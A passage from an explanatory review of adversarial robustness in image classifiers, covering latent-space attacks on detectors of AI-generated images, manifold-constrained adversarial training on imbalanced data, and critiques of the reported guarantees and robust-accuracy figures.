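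The guarantee excludes almost every perturbation that pixel PGD would produce, because the covariance of 500 images has at most 499 directions with any variance, which makes the ellipsoid flat. The guarantee also assumes that the noise keeps the shape chosen for the original image. If an attacker submits an altered image, the method would look up new neighbours and use different noise, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Niazi and colleagues also note that pixel distance may be a poor way to find neighbours for unaligned photographs.

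### Training detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are an unusually clear test case for latent attacks, because altering the latent code can't change the image's true class. The image still comes from the generator, so the correct label is still "generated".

In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked two detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the prompt and the diffusion model fixed and adjusted only the starting noise, taking up to 100 gradient steps to make the detector classify the image as real. They used 1,000 prompts of the form "photo of a" followed by an ImageNet label. The detectors correctly classified the images made from the original noise, but the search found several successful attacks for every prompt, often within about ten steps. They could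 try new random seeds for each prompt, so the search may have failed from some starting noises.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned patterns specific to the starting noise instead of more general traces of the generator. They collected six successful images per prompt, labelled all 6,000 as generated, and continued training the detectors with them. The detectors then did better on images from generators not represented in their training data, including newer models such as Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Stutz and colleagues similarly found that on-manifold training improves ordinary accuracy, but here the improvement extends to images from other generators.

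### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. One of the classifiers that Salvatore and colleagues compared in 2026 has a robust accuracy of 71%, which is still well below the accuracy of about 95% that ordinary networks reach on unaltered images.

Accuracy is lower when some classes have few training images. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) trained networks on versions of three image sets in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong pixel attacks.

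| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 45.2% | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| Best earlier method for imbalanced data | 52.6% | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| Xian and colleagues | 55.1% | 34.6% | 26.4% |

Their method keeps the usual pixel limit but changes what PGD looks for during training:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · d(φ(x + δ))

The function φ gives the network's internal features, and d is the squared distance from those features to the nearest output of a small generator for class y. The penalty steers the search towards examples that still resemble the class. An additional term spreads the classifier's weight vectors evenly, so that large classes don't crowd out small ones.

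On CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone raised robust accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6%, and the spreading term alone raised it to 28.6%. The full method reached 34.6%, a gain about twice the sum of the separate gains. For the rarest classes, the penalty alone helped more than the spreading term, raising robust accuracy from 12.1% to 15.8%.

It is doubtful whether the generators describe a manifold. Xian and colleagues train each one to minimise the squared difference between its output for a random code and the features of a random image from the class. Because the code is unrelated to the image, the best solution is to ignore the code and always return the class's average features. In that case, d is the distance to a single point.

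Xian and colleagues also state a theorem that the loss under any attack within the pixel limit exceeds their training objective by at most a term proportional to 1/λ. This can't hold in general, because a large λ removes off-manifold examples from the training search but doesn't stop an attacker from using them. For example, the networks trained only on latent attacks in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* had accuracies of 0.25% or less under pixel PGD. Xian and colleagues' networks do better because their penalty is mild enough that the search still finds useful pixel perturbations.

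All of these robust accuracies measure resistance to small pixel changes only. DMAT trains its network against both pixel and latent attacks, but an attacker who could choose between them would reduce its accuracy on ten categories to at most 20.53%.
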